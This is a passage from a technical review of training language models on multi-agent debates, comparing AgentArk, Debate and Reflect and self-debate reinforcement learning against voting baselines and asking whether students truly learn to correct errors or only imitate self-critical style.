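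The student then trains with GRPO. It generates several responses to each question, the process reward model scores their steps, and each response's combined score becomes its reward. The reward includes no separate check of the final answer. GRPO also gives each response a single advantage, which applies to good and bad steps alike, so the detail in the step scores is lost.

Suppose the combined score is the average of the step scores, each sound step scores 0.9, and the mistaken step of adding the percentages together scores 0.2. A response with three sound steps scores 0.9. One that starts with the mistake and then repairs it in three sound steps scores 0.725, and one that makes the mistake, adds one sound step and stops at the wrong answer, 34, scores 0.55. Training would favour repairing the mistake over leaving it, and avoiding it over repairing it. This is sensible if the aim is a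 good final answer, but it means that a student can improve under process-aware distillation while writing fewer corrections.

### How much AgentArk's students gained

Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8 percent over the untrained students. The average gain was 4 to 6 percent on tests from the same domain as the training data and 1 to 3 percent on tests from other domains. The largest single gains were 30 and 7 percent.

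These averages hide large differences between students. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, after training on GSM8K debates by Qwen3 32B.

| Student | Untrained | Successful traces | Varied traces | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 88.17 | 86.73 | 87.11 | 89.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.28 | 75.77 | 77.80 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.14 | 69.70 | 70.78 | 70.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.10 | 63.23 | 66.26 | 63.07 |
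| Qwen3 0.6B | 41.93 | 39.04 | 48.67 | 42.84 |

Gemma gains at least 12 points from every kind of training, far more than most of the other models. The appendix shows the same pattern in 180 GSM8K scores for different combinations of student, teacher, training data and method. These scores average 2.2 points above those of the untrained students, but only 0.1 points above when Gemma is excluded. The 4.8 percent figure must therefore come from a different selection of results or measure relative gains instead of points.

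Process-aware distillation almost never lowered a GSM8K score, so it looks better than that average suggests, but its gains were small. Qwen3 8B gained 0.2 to 0.3 points when the teacher was Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B itself, and 0.5 to 1.0 when the teacher was Qwen3 32B. On GSM8K, 0.3 points is four questions. Training on traces did worse, lowering the same student's score in 23 of 24 runs. Qwen3 8B already gets 88 percent of GSM8K right, which leaves little room to improve. It gained more on MedMCQA, where process-aware training on medical questions raised its score from 59.65 to 63.12 percent. Still, debates among copies of Qwen3 8B raised its GSM8K score by at most 0.3 points, which is little evidence that a model can improve itself this way without a stronger teacher.

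Varied traces worked better for weaker students. In the table, they outperformed process-aware distillation for every student except Qwen3 8B, and by nearly six points for the smallest model. They also required much less compute. Fine-tuning a student with 8 billion parameters on varied traces took about 8 hours on one H100 processor, while process-aware distillation took about 20 hours on eight of them.

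The reasoning in the traces matters. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned students on only the final answers to GSM8K questions, Qwen3 8B fell to 81.35 percent and Llama to 63.61 percent, both well below their scores when trained on traces. Good worked solutions could account for that difference even if they included no criticism.

Small students also had trouble using richer debates. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of debating agents from five to ten and twenty, Qwen3 8B continued to improve slightly, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained nothing further and sometimes got worse. They suggest that it could not learn from such long and varied reasoning. Model size also mattered when students trained on GSM8K were tested on open-ended tasks. In meeting summarisation, the score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 14.94 to 17.82 for Qwen3 8B and from 14.79 to 15.60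 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model showed little transfer from its training.

Luo and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with another of their conclusions, that the size of the process reward model matters more than the size of the student and that a large reward model helps even a small student. The smallest student averaged 42.63 percent on GSM8K with both the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 8B averaged 88.52 percent with the smaller reward model and 88.59 with the larger. On MedMCQA, the size of the reward model also changed the averages by less than 0.2 points.

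### Judging between two of one's own answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains the student on its own mistakes and criticism. In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the student writes eight answers to each maths question. Each answer earns +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 otherwise. When the eight include both right and wrong answers, the method can pick two of them for a debate.

One way to pick the two responses is at random. They may then agree, which the paper describes as useful practice at confirming an answer. Another is to take one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, which guarantees that they disagree. The method shuffles their order because the most common answer is more often right, and the student might otherwise learn to choose by position.

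The debate prompt labels one of these answers as the student's own and the other as another agent's. It instructs the student to list the points of conflict, criticise them step by step, either defend its answer or admit the mistake and switch, and then write out a clean solution. The student generates four or eight such responses, depending on the model, and each again receives a reward of +1 or −1 according to its final answer.

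Suppose the student's eight answers to the shirt question are 34 five times, 33 twice and 30 once. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each 33 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The two most common answers, 34 and 33, go into the debate. If six of the eight debate responses end at 33 and two end at 34, the mean reward is +0.5, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73. The two debated answers are part of the prompt, so they get no advantage at this stage.

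Here the student's own criticism is part of the text that training makes more or less likely. If the student writes that the tax applies to the discounted price and then gives the correct answer, 33, that sentence also receives the positive advantage. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a false objection followed by 33 is reinforced just as much. Even if the two answers under discussion were both wrong, such as 34 and 30, the student could still earn the reward by solving the problem again.

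Self-debate avoids the incentive that SCoRe's reward creates for deliberate mistakes. It scores first answers only against each other, and debate responses only against each other, so a later correction doesn't raise the first answer's reward. Labelling one of the student's answers as another agent's may also help with the blind spot that Tsui measured, since models found errors more easily when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

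The table gives the average accuracy of single answers, in percent, over four sets of competition problems: MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The first column of results is for the same model after reinforcement learning on the same collection of questions without the debates.

| Model | Without debates | With random pairs | With the two most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
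| Qwen3 4B | 51.1 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 56.3 |

This baseline is harder to beat than those for Debate and Reflect or AgentArk, which makes the largest model's gain of 3.6 points more impressive. That model improved on all four tests, for example from 83.2 to 85.4 on MATH500 and from 26.1 to 32.6 on AIME 2024. The smaller models gained less. With random pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 24.9 to 20.4 on AIME 2025, and with the two most common answers it lost slightly on MATH500. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a few of them can move a score by several points, even though every score averages 32 attempts per problem.

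Some of the gain could come from extra training, because the debates add updates to the model. *Learning from Self-Debate* checked this by stopping the 4-billion-parameter model's training after 125 steps instead of 200, so that it used less computation than the baseline. A majority vote over five of its direct answers then scored 51.8 percent, compared with 52.8 for the baseline and 54.2 after full training. So with the smaller training budget, this model lost its advantage in answering without a debate. The paper reports no such check for the 8-billion-parameter model.

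Most of the useful debate training also happened early, because the student became good at settling these disagreements. Once all its responses to a debate were right, it learned nothing more from them.

### Whose errors, whose truth and what remains at the end

| | Debate and Reflect | AgentArk | Self-debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose errors does the criticism address? | The student's and the teachers' | The teachers' | The student's |
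| Who supplies the truth? | The answer key | The answer key for final answers, the consensus for steps | The answer key |
| Does the student train to write criticism? | No | Only if a copied trace contains it | Yes, in the debate turn |
| Does the finished model write criticism when it answers? | Only if asked to review | Sometimes, within its answer | Not in a separate turn unless given a rival answer |

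Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first row matters a great deal, because a model that learned to correct a fixed set of old mistakes got worse at correcting its current ones. Self-debate fits that finding best, because every debate uses answers the student has just written. Debate and Reflect includes the student's own mistakes but collects them once, before training. The first stage of training alone doubles the student's accuracy on MATH, so by the time the student learns from the trees, it may no longer make many of those mistakes. AgentArk's process-aware training does score the student's current responses, but its reward model learned from the teachers' steps and might fail to detect a kind of error the teachers never make.

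Answer keys protect all these methods from a debate that settles on a wrong answer such as 34. This is a clear advantage over training toward an unchecked consensus, but it limits the methods to questions whose answers someone already knows. Debate and Reflect also uses the answer key in the criticism itself. Its agents reflect only after learning that they were wrong and seeing the correct answer, whereas a model reviewing its own work has to decide whether there is anything to fix. Self-debate is closer to that situation, because the student doesn't know which of the two answers is right. But the student can still infer from a disagreement that at least one answer is wrong, while a model working alone has no disagreement to learn from.

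The main accuracy results for Debate and Reflect and AgentArk, like self-debate's single-answer scores, come from answers the finished models gave without a separate review. They measure first-pass accuracy and any checking within the answer. There may be little such checking. On the three MMLU Pro subjects, the Debate and Reflect student used about 529 tokens per question, compared with 627 for the untrained model and 16,770 for a full debate. Self-debate's second turn takes place only if someone supplies a rival answer.

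In AgentArk's case study, the trained model also corrected itself less than the untrained one, even though an automatic judge rated AgentArk's students higher for checking their steps. In the problem, Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The untrained model correctly added these up to 27, then wrote that the answer was 24 and kept rechecking its sum without settling on an answer. The trained student reached 27 in four steps, repeated the same steps, and stated that its reasoning was correct.

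## Whether the debate adds anything beyond independent answers and a vote

All these training methods rest on the assumption that an exchange between agents produces something worth teaching. A sceptic could doubt this, because three agents could instead answer the shirt question separately and vote. If a debate is right no more often than such a vote, the sceptic argues, the exchange corrected nothing, and a student trained on the debate learns nothing that the separate answers couldn't have taught it.

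There is good evidence that debate is no more accurate than a vote, at least among copies of one model not trained to debate. Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence that debate corrects nothing, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. Few experiments have fairly tested whether debates make better training data than separate answers.

### Why belief can stay constant on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) explain the strength of voting with a simple model of how agents change their minds. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. The agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is the standard Bayesian update.

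Suppose three agents each give the right price, 33, a weight of 3 and give 34 a weight of 2. Each then assigns the right price a probability of 3/5, or 0.6. After they answer, each agent adds three counts to its weights, bringing their total to 8.

| Agents that answer 33 | Chance of this | New belief in 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
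| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

In the shirt debate, the agents first answer 34, 33 and 34, so each agent's belief in 33, the right answer, falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If all three had answered 33, it would have risen to 0.75. The average of the four possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 0.6.

The same happens with any starting weights. If the weights total S, the belief in the right answer is p, and an agent reads N answers, it expects Np of them to be right. Its expected new belief is

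(pS + pN) ÷ (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates still move towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

A vote does better than a single agent because it combines independent answers. If each of three agents has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. In this model, the figure falls slightly, to 64.2 percent, if the agents read one another's answers once before voting, because they have all updated on the same answers and now tend to be right or wrong together. Choi and colleagues also prove that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, the chance that a vote finds it approaches certainty as the number of independent agents grows, even if each agent is right less than half the time.

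The constant-belief result requires the answers an agent reads to be, on average, as reliable as its own. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail if three agents sit in a line and each reads only its own answer and those of its immediate neighbours. Suppose each starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, and only the left agent answers correctly. From left to right, their beliefs in the right answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which average 0.383. The middle agent reads all three answers in the next round, so its expected belief falls slightly below 0.4.

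A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. Under this assumption, B's objection that the tax applies to the discounted price has no more effect than "33" with no explanation, and a careless "34" has an equal effect in the other direction. If good reasoning persuades agents more often than bad reasoning does, the result no longer holds. The theorem shows that debate can't help agents that only count answers, but it doesn't show whether language models behave that way.

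The result also covers repeated self-refinement, which Choi and colleagues treat as an agent reading only its own previous answer. With weights of 3 and 2, such an agent answers 33 six times in ten, which raises its belief in 33 to 4/6. Otherwise it answers 34, and its belief in 33 falls to 3/6. The average belief in 33 is still 0.6. Rereading an answer makes the model more confident in whatever it wrote, so a self-critical student would also need some way to judge the answer.

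### Votes against debates on the same questions

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven tests, using five copies of either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. In the debates, every agent read every other agent's responses, and the majority's answer was final. The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent. Two of the tests come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF, it predicts which of two texts people preferred as more helpful and less harmful.

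| Test | One agent | Vote | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| MMLU medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| MMLU formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

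Voting scores higher on average than two rounds of debate, even though it uses only five responses and the debate uses fifteen, counting the first answers. The order is the same for Llama, which averages 62.0 percent alone, 72.4 with a vote and 69.3 after two rounds of debate.

For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate average 70.4 percent and the vote averages 69.1. The differences are too small to show that debate is better on such tests (on formal logic, the gap is two questions out of 126), but they make it too strong to say that voting accounts for all of debate's gains. For Llama, the vote also scored higher than debate on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonSenseQA.

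The evidence that belief stays constant is also uneven. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. It mostly is, but on formal logic Qwen's average falls from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. On arithmetic, the average in the first round listed is 54.0 percent, far below the 81.4 percent of an agent working alone. If that round follows the first exchange, as it seems to, accuracy fell sharply before it levelled off. Agents that merely counted answers would not lose so much accuracy on simple sums. Some responses may have hit the 512-token limit or omitted the required final-answer format.

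The method used to extract final answers from agents' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0 percent. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 percent and debate 88.7 percent. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from answers that the program failed to extract.

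With stronger models, voting and debate scored nearly the same. With five copies of Qwen2.5 32B, the vote reached 94.3 percent on GSM8K and a two-round debate reached 94.0 percent. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and a one-round debate differed by at most one point on each of four tests. Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate tied with or lost to a vote over an equal number of answers. For copies of an ordinary model, then, debate does not improve accuracy over a vote.

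### What useful criticism adds

*Learning from Self-Debate* extends the theory to agents that judge what they read. After each round, an agent adds weight to answers based on both how often they appeared and its private criticism. If its criticism is better than its current belief at identifying the right answer, its expected belief in that answer rises.

Take the agents from the example above, with weights of 3 on 33 and 2 on 34. Reading three answers adds 3 to the total as before, of which 1.8 is expected to go to 33. Now let criticism add another 2, of which an average of 1.6 goes to 33 because the agents usually see that the tax applies to the discounted price. The expected belief is

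(3 + 1.8 + 1.6) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.64.

If the agent's criticism had only reflected its existing belief, it would have given 33 a share of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The difference, 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, is what the paper calls the critique advantage, written δ. In general,

expected new belief = p + δ ÷ (S + C),

where S is the total weight before the round and C is the weight that the round adds. In the example, this is 0.6 + 0.4/10. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to Choi and colleagues' result. If criticism favours wrong answers, δ is negative and debate makes the agents worse.

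Each round adds less than the one before because S keeps growing. If δ stays at 0.4, the second round adds 0.4/15, or 0.027, and the third adds 0.4/20, or 0.020. But δ stays at 0.4 only if the criticism improves as the belief rises. If the agents always put 80 percent of their critical weight on 33, the second round adds only 0.021 and the third 0.014, and the expected belief can never pass that 80 percent, however many rounds they debate.

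The vote at the end also weakens as the agents read the same material and start to agree. *Learning from Self-Debate* measures this with an effective number of voters, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is how strongly their answers are correlated. Five agents with a ρ of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent voters. Debate may therefore help in early rounds and hurt in later ones. The paper found this pattern on its three sets of contest problems, but not on MATH500.

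The theorem assumes a positive δ, so experiments must test whether training on debates produces one and makes criticism better. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four maths tests after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training that adds debates between the student's two most common answers. The votes and debates in the first four results columns use five agents, and the debates last one round.

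| Model | Ordinary: vote | Ordinary: debate | Self-debate: vote | Self-debate: debate | Self-debate: larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

Debate adds almost nothing to the vote after ordinary training, as Choi and colleagues would predict, but it adds 1.7 to 4.9 points after self-debate training. Extra computation probably doesn't explain this, because debate still scored 4 points higher than a vote in the 4-billion-parameter model's shorter training run. Individual agents also went from wrong to right more often on all four tests and from right to wrong less often on three, so a model can evidently learn to do more than follow the majority.

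The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers, with 32 answers per problem on the contest tests and four on MATH500. The vote still beats the debate for every model. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.4 percent with a vote over four answers and 88.2 percent with a debate among five agents. The two evaluations used different software, and they didn't use equal compute, since 32 answers are more than the ten that a one-round debate produces. But the results leave open whether the same compute would improve accuracy more if it were used for a larger vote.

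The advantage was also very small outside mathematics. On four other tests, including CommonSenseQA and medical questions, debate among agents trained this way raised the average from 73.6 to 73.8 percent.

### Who persuades whom

If agents can judge arguments but often don't, the rules of the debate may be the cause. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* examines this with pairs of different models that must decide whether another model's response contains an error. The two models made different mistakes, so debate could have reduced errors considerably. Choosing whichever model was right when they disagreed would have produced 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than using the better model alone.

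The debates left most of that potential unused. The paper's F2 score combines the share of real errors a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and gives more weight to the first. When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Some debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour or made overconfident claims. Pairs that sought agreement tended to score near the average of their two models, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree with the weaker one. Seeking agreement helped only when the two models were about equally good.

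The paper proposes asking debaters to quote their evidence, look for faults in their own claims and supply what the other has missed. It reports that this beats both individual models and votes among repeated answers at the same token budget. If others confirmed that result, it would be more persuasive than the paper's mathematical proof. The proof defines collaborative debaters as agents that aim to give the judge new information about the truth, but a model prompted to behave that way may not do so.

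*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study accepted at NeurIPS 2026, concerns judges who read adversarial debates. It doesn't test distillation or agents that answer together. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. About half started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic. Reading a one-sided case from a single model did not help them.

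The paper's title slightly oversimplifies the results for AI judges, which varied from model to model. With no belief implanted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that change could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Copies of one model that debate a maths problem share the same training, so each has little information that the others lack, though one may still detect a wrong step in another's work.

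In a later stage of the study, which comes closer to cooperative debate, panels of AI judges read, exchanged their reasons over three rounds, and then answered again. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 percent of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The pattern reversed among seven judges drawn from different models. Judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 11.1 percent of the time, and those in a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one 27.8 percent of the time.

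The researchers set the judges' initial beliefs through instructions, so some judges that refused to change their minds may have just been following those instructions. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the result can't be attributed to model diversity alone. It still suggests a problem for distillation. Copies of the student make the mistakes that the student needs to learn to correct, but when only a minority of the copies is right, that minority seems especially likely to give in, as B does in the bad version of the shirt debate. A mixed group of teachers may argue better, but the mistakes they argue about may be ones that the student rarely makes.

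### Corrections that cancel out

Even if debate and voting are equally accurate, debate may still correct many answers. In Srivastava and colleagues' debates among copies of Llama 3B, agents corrected hundreds of answers but made nearly as many correct ones wrong. A designer with an answer key can keep the corrections for training and discard most of the rest. The constant-belief result doesn't rule this out, since it describes the average over all debates, not just the selected ones.

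The sceptic can reply that many of these corrections may be luck. If an agent that is right 60 percent of the time answers a hundred questions again without reading anything, it will go from wrong to right about 24 times (0.4 × 0.6 × 100) and from right to wrong equally often. Selecting the 24 improvements would yield "corrective" traces that could still teach good solutions, even though no criticism in them had any effect.

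In the download problem, both models started with wrong answers, and ChatGPT then found the right one, 160. This example has the same weakness as evidence for debate, because a third independent attempt might also have produced 160. Before attributing such corrections to the debate, an experimenter would need to have the agents answer again without seeing one another's work and count how many of the corrections still occur.

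Choi and colleagues ran a variant that shows how much selection can matter. Once an agent gave the right answer, the program used the answer key to lock that answer for all later rounds. After five rounds, Qwen's average reached 82.9 percent, against 76.9 for the ordinary vote. Debates evidently do produce right answers that the first vote missed. But locking them also gives agents that are still wrong an extra attempt each round, like the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised, and the vote got no extra attempts.

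Choi and colleagues tried a rule that needs no answer key, which lets agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised the average accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still slightly below a vote with no debate. The rule helped by stopping agents from abandoning good answers, which doesn't teach a student model anything about finding errors.

### Training data with and without debate

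Debate adds something to distillation only if a student learns more from debates than from independent answers to the same questions. This could happen even if debate is no more accurate than a vote, because only debates contain objections and revisions. A more accurate debate could still teach the student nothing except better solutions. In *MAGDi*'s experiments, training on the teachers' first answers alone produced most of the student's gain.

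Srivastava and colleagues compared training on all their traces with training only on questions that the agents had debated. Training on all the traces scored an average of 4.43 points higher. However, the full set contained more data, and questions that cause disagreement are probably harder and have less reliable consensus answers. The result is therefore not clear evidence against debate, even though the debated questions are the ones where the agents had disagreements to resolve. A fairer comparison would have matched the debated questions with an equal number that the agents agreed on immediately.

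In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues compare their students with an untrained model and with a full debate. These comparisons show that the training data helped, but not how much of the benefit came from debate rather than from a strong teacher's good solutions. In a preliminary test of other ways to generate traces, students trained on independent samples seem to have done about as well as those trained on traces from another multi-agent protocol. That would fit earlier work that Luo and colleagues cite, in which removing or disturbing the structure of a multi-agent system barely lowered its performance. They take that work to mean that the reasoning matters more than how the agents are arranged. If so, a sceptic could ask why anyone should use a multi-agent arrangement to generate the traces.

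Samanta and colleagues provide the best evidence for using debate to produce labels. They argue that debate gives a richer signal than a vote, and students trained on debate labels usually did better than students trained on labels from a single round of voting. Both sets of labels came from the same model and questions, but debate took an extra round of computation. That round may have helped simply because an agent that hit the token limit in its first answer could read a finished solution and then complete its own. A vote among more first answers, using as many tokens as the debate, would be a better control.

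| Comparison | Same questions? | Same source of answers? | Same amount of text or computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGDi*: first answers or all rounds | Yes | Yes | No, later rounds add text |
| Srivastava and colleagues: all questions or only debated ones | No | Yes | No, the full set is larger |
| Samanta and colleagues: debate labels or vote labels | Yes | Yes | No, debate takes another round |
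| *Learning from Self-Debate*: with or without debate turns | Same collection | Yes, the student | No, except that a shorter run used less than the baseline |

The self-debate comparison is the most informative of these, because the same answer key supplies the reward in both conditions and the shorter run limits the effect of extra training. In the shorter run, the advantage remained only when the agents debated. The student had learned to use a rival answer but still needed to be given one. Its disagreements also came from independent samples, which the program put side by side only afterwards. So even the strongest case for training on debate requires only a student that has to decide between two conflicting answers, which can be generated without a conversation among several agents.

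## Whether trained models correct errors or only sound self-critical

When a trained student model answers alone, no other agent offers a competing answer, so the student has to do any checking itself. The only visible sign of checking is the text it writes, and that text could come from a student that finds errors or from one that has only learned to write like debating agents. Few experiments on debate-trained models can distinguish these cases, so much of the evidence comes from general research on imitation and reflection.

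### Ratings of AgentArk's students

Luo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They argue that process-aware distillation, which rewards steps that resemble the debaters' consensus, improves a student model's reasoning as well as its accuracy. They sampled 100 examples from each dataset and had another language model, InternLM 2.5, score the outputs on four qualities, including intermediate verification (checking each step) and error localisation (identifying and correcting mistakes). The table also gives perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better).

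| Student | Step decomposition | Intermediate verification | Error localisation | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.75 | 2.41 | 1.97 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| Successful traces | 3.13 | 3.48 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| Varied traces | 3.38 | 4.04 | 2.91 | 3.07 | 1.56 |
| Process-aware | 3.23 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 3.96 | 1.80 |

In Luo and colleagues' table, varied traces score higher than process-aware training on step decomposition and error localisation and trail by only 0.03 on verification, which contradicts their statement that process-aware training scores highest on every metric. Localisation is the quality closest to self-correction, and the method that leads on it selects traces for variety without scoring their steps. Process-aware training raised the verification score about twice as much as the localisation score. A student model that had learned to check its work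 without finding errors would show this pattern, but so would one that made fewer errors.

The scores can't show whether a student corrects errors or only sounds self-critical, because that depends on what it would have written if a step had been wrong. Suppose a student is pricing the 60-dollar bag with 20 percent off and 5 percent tax, and writes that it has checked that the tax applies to 48 dollars. A grader would reasonably reward this as verification, but would give the same score for this answer to a student that adds such a sentence to every step, right or wrong. To tell the two apart, the grader would have to see what each writes after a mistake.

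Perplexity is even less informative about self-correction. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Luo and colleagues calculated it on the reasoning in reference solutions to GSM8K questions, so the student wrote nothing itself. A lower value means that the student gives more probability to solutions like these, which presumably contain few mistakes to correct. Perplexity doesn't track accuracy well either. In the smallest Qwen3 student, which was used for the perplexity test, training on successful traces from GSM8K debates lowered both perplexity and the GSM8K score, while process-aware training lowered perplexity least and raised the score slightly.

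The case study of Cindy's eggs, in which the untrained model kept rechecking its correct total of 27, has another problem as evidence of learned correction. In the debate Luo and colleagues print for the same question, all five debaters answer 27 straight away. The later ones add only that they have verified or confirmed the steps, so there was no correction for the student to learn from. The trained student gave 27 and kept it, which is an improvement, and the same behaviour across many questions would mean a lower spoiling rate. But the example only shows the student leaving a right answer alone, and it could just as easily have declared its reasoning correct after a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues also count more visible checking as progress in the ratings and less of it as progress here. Both could be progress if the student now checks where it needs to, but neither result shows whether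 it does.

It would be much better evidence to know how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, but Luo and colleagues report neither rate. The closest results for other debate-trained models are also incomplete. The Debate and Reflect student got a few more answers right after review, but this net gain doesn't show how many right answers it spoiled. Students trained on self-debate went from wrong to right more often, but they could see other agents' answers.

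### Copying a style

An older experiment shows how much better a model can imitate style than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly user-shared ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

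The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model with the most training did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent before training. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list in 83 percent of these cases. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57 to 98 percent. Factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

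Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expertise or much time missed errors in confident, well-organised answers. The trends were the same when GPT-4 replaced the human raters. This is a reason for caution about the ratings in AgentArk, where one language model rated another.

Imitation can improve accuracy as well as style when the training data resemble the test. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the test, its score rose from 20 to 27 percent. Most debate distillation is similarly narrow, with models trained on maths debates and tested on maths problems, so the gains in accuracy are unsurprising. It remains unclear whether the student also learns to find errors or only to solve that kind of problem.

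### Words that signal reflection and steps that follow from one another

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the effect of self-critical language from that of the reasoning around it. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,618 long traces from QwQ, a model whose output often includes doubts and revisions. They then damaged the traces in various ways and repeated the training. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests, in percent.

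| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Undamaged traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| Every sentence with a word such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Most of the gain remained without the words that signal reflection, and models could learn to use these words without becoming more accurate. After training on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted, the model used such words 45 times as often as before training, but was less accurate. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92 percent of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other traces would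 write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Li and colleagues infer that a student model needs traces whose steps follow logically from one another, including dead ends and the backtracking from them. Deleting steps also shortens the traces, which could explain some of the resulting loss, but shuffling the steps removed the gain without changing the traces' length.

Debate transcripts can easily have the same defect. *MAGDi*, for example, trained its student on revised responses without the objections that prompted them. Nobody has shown that debate training fails for this reason, but a student trained this way could learn to begin its answers with a change of mind.

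### Errors in the model's own text

A model can also be able to correct an error but not do so. Tsui measures this as a "blind spot", which is how much worse models are at correcting planted errors in their own text than in the user's. The averages reported earlier came from open-weight models and mostly from maths. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, and an average of 62.8 percent on logic puzzles and object tracking.

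In a debate, agent B reads agent A's wrong answer as someone else's text, and models are best at correcting errors in text they didn't write. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may help for this reason. A distilled student has to object to an answer it wrote itself, so distillation removes the condition that made the objection easier.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common fine-tuning collections, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections. The blind spot, averaged over three tests, shrank by 76 percent.

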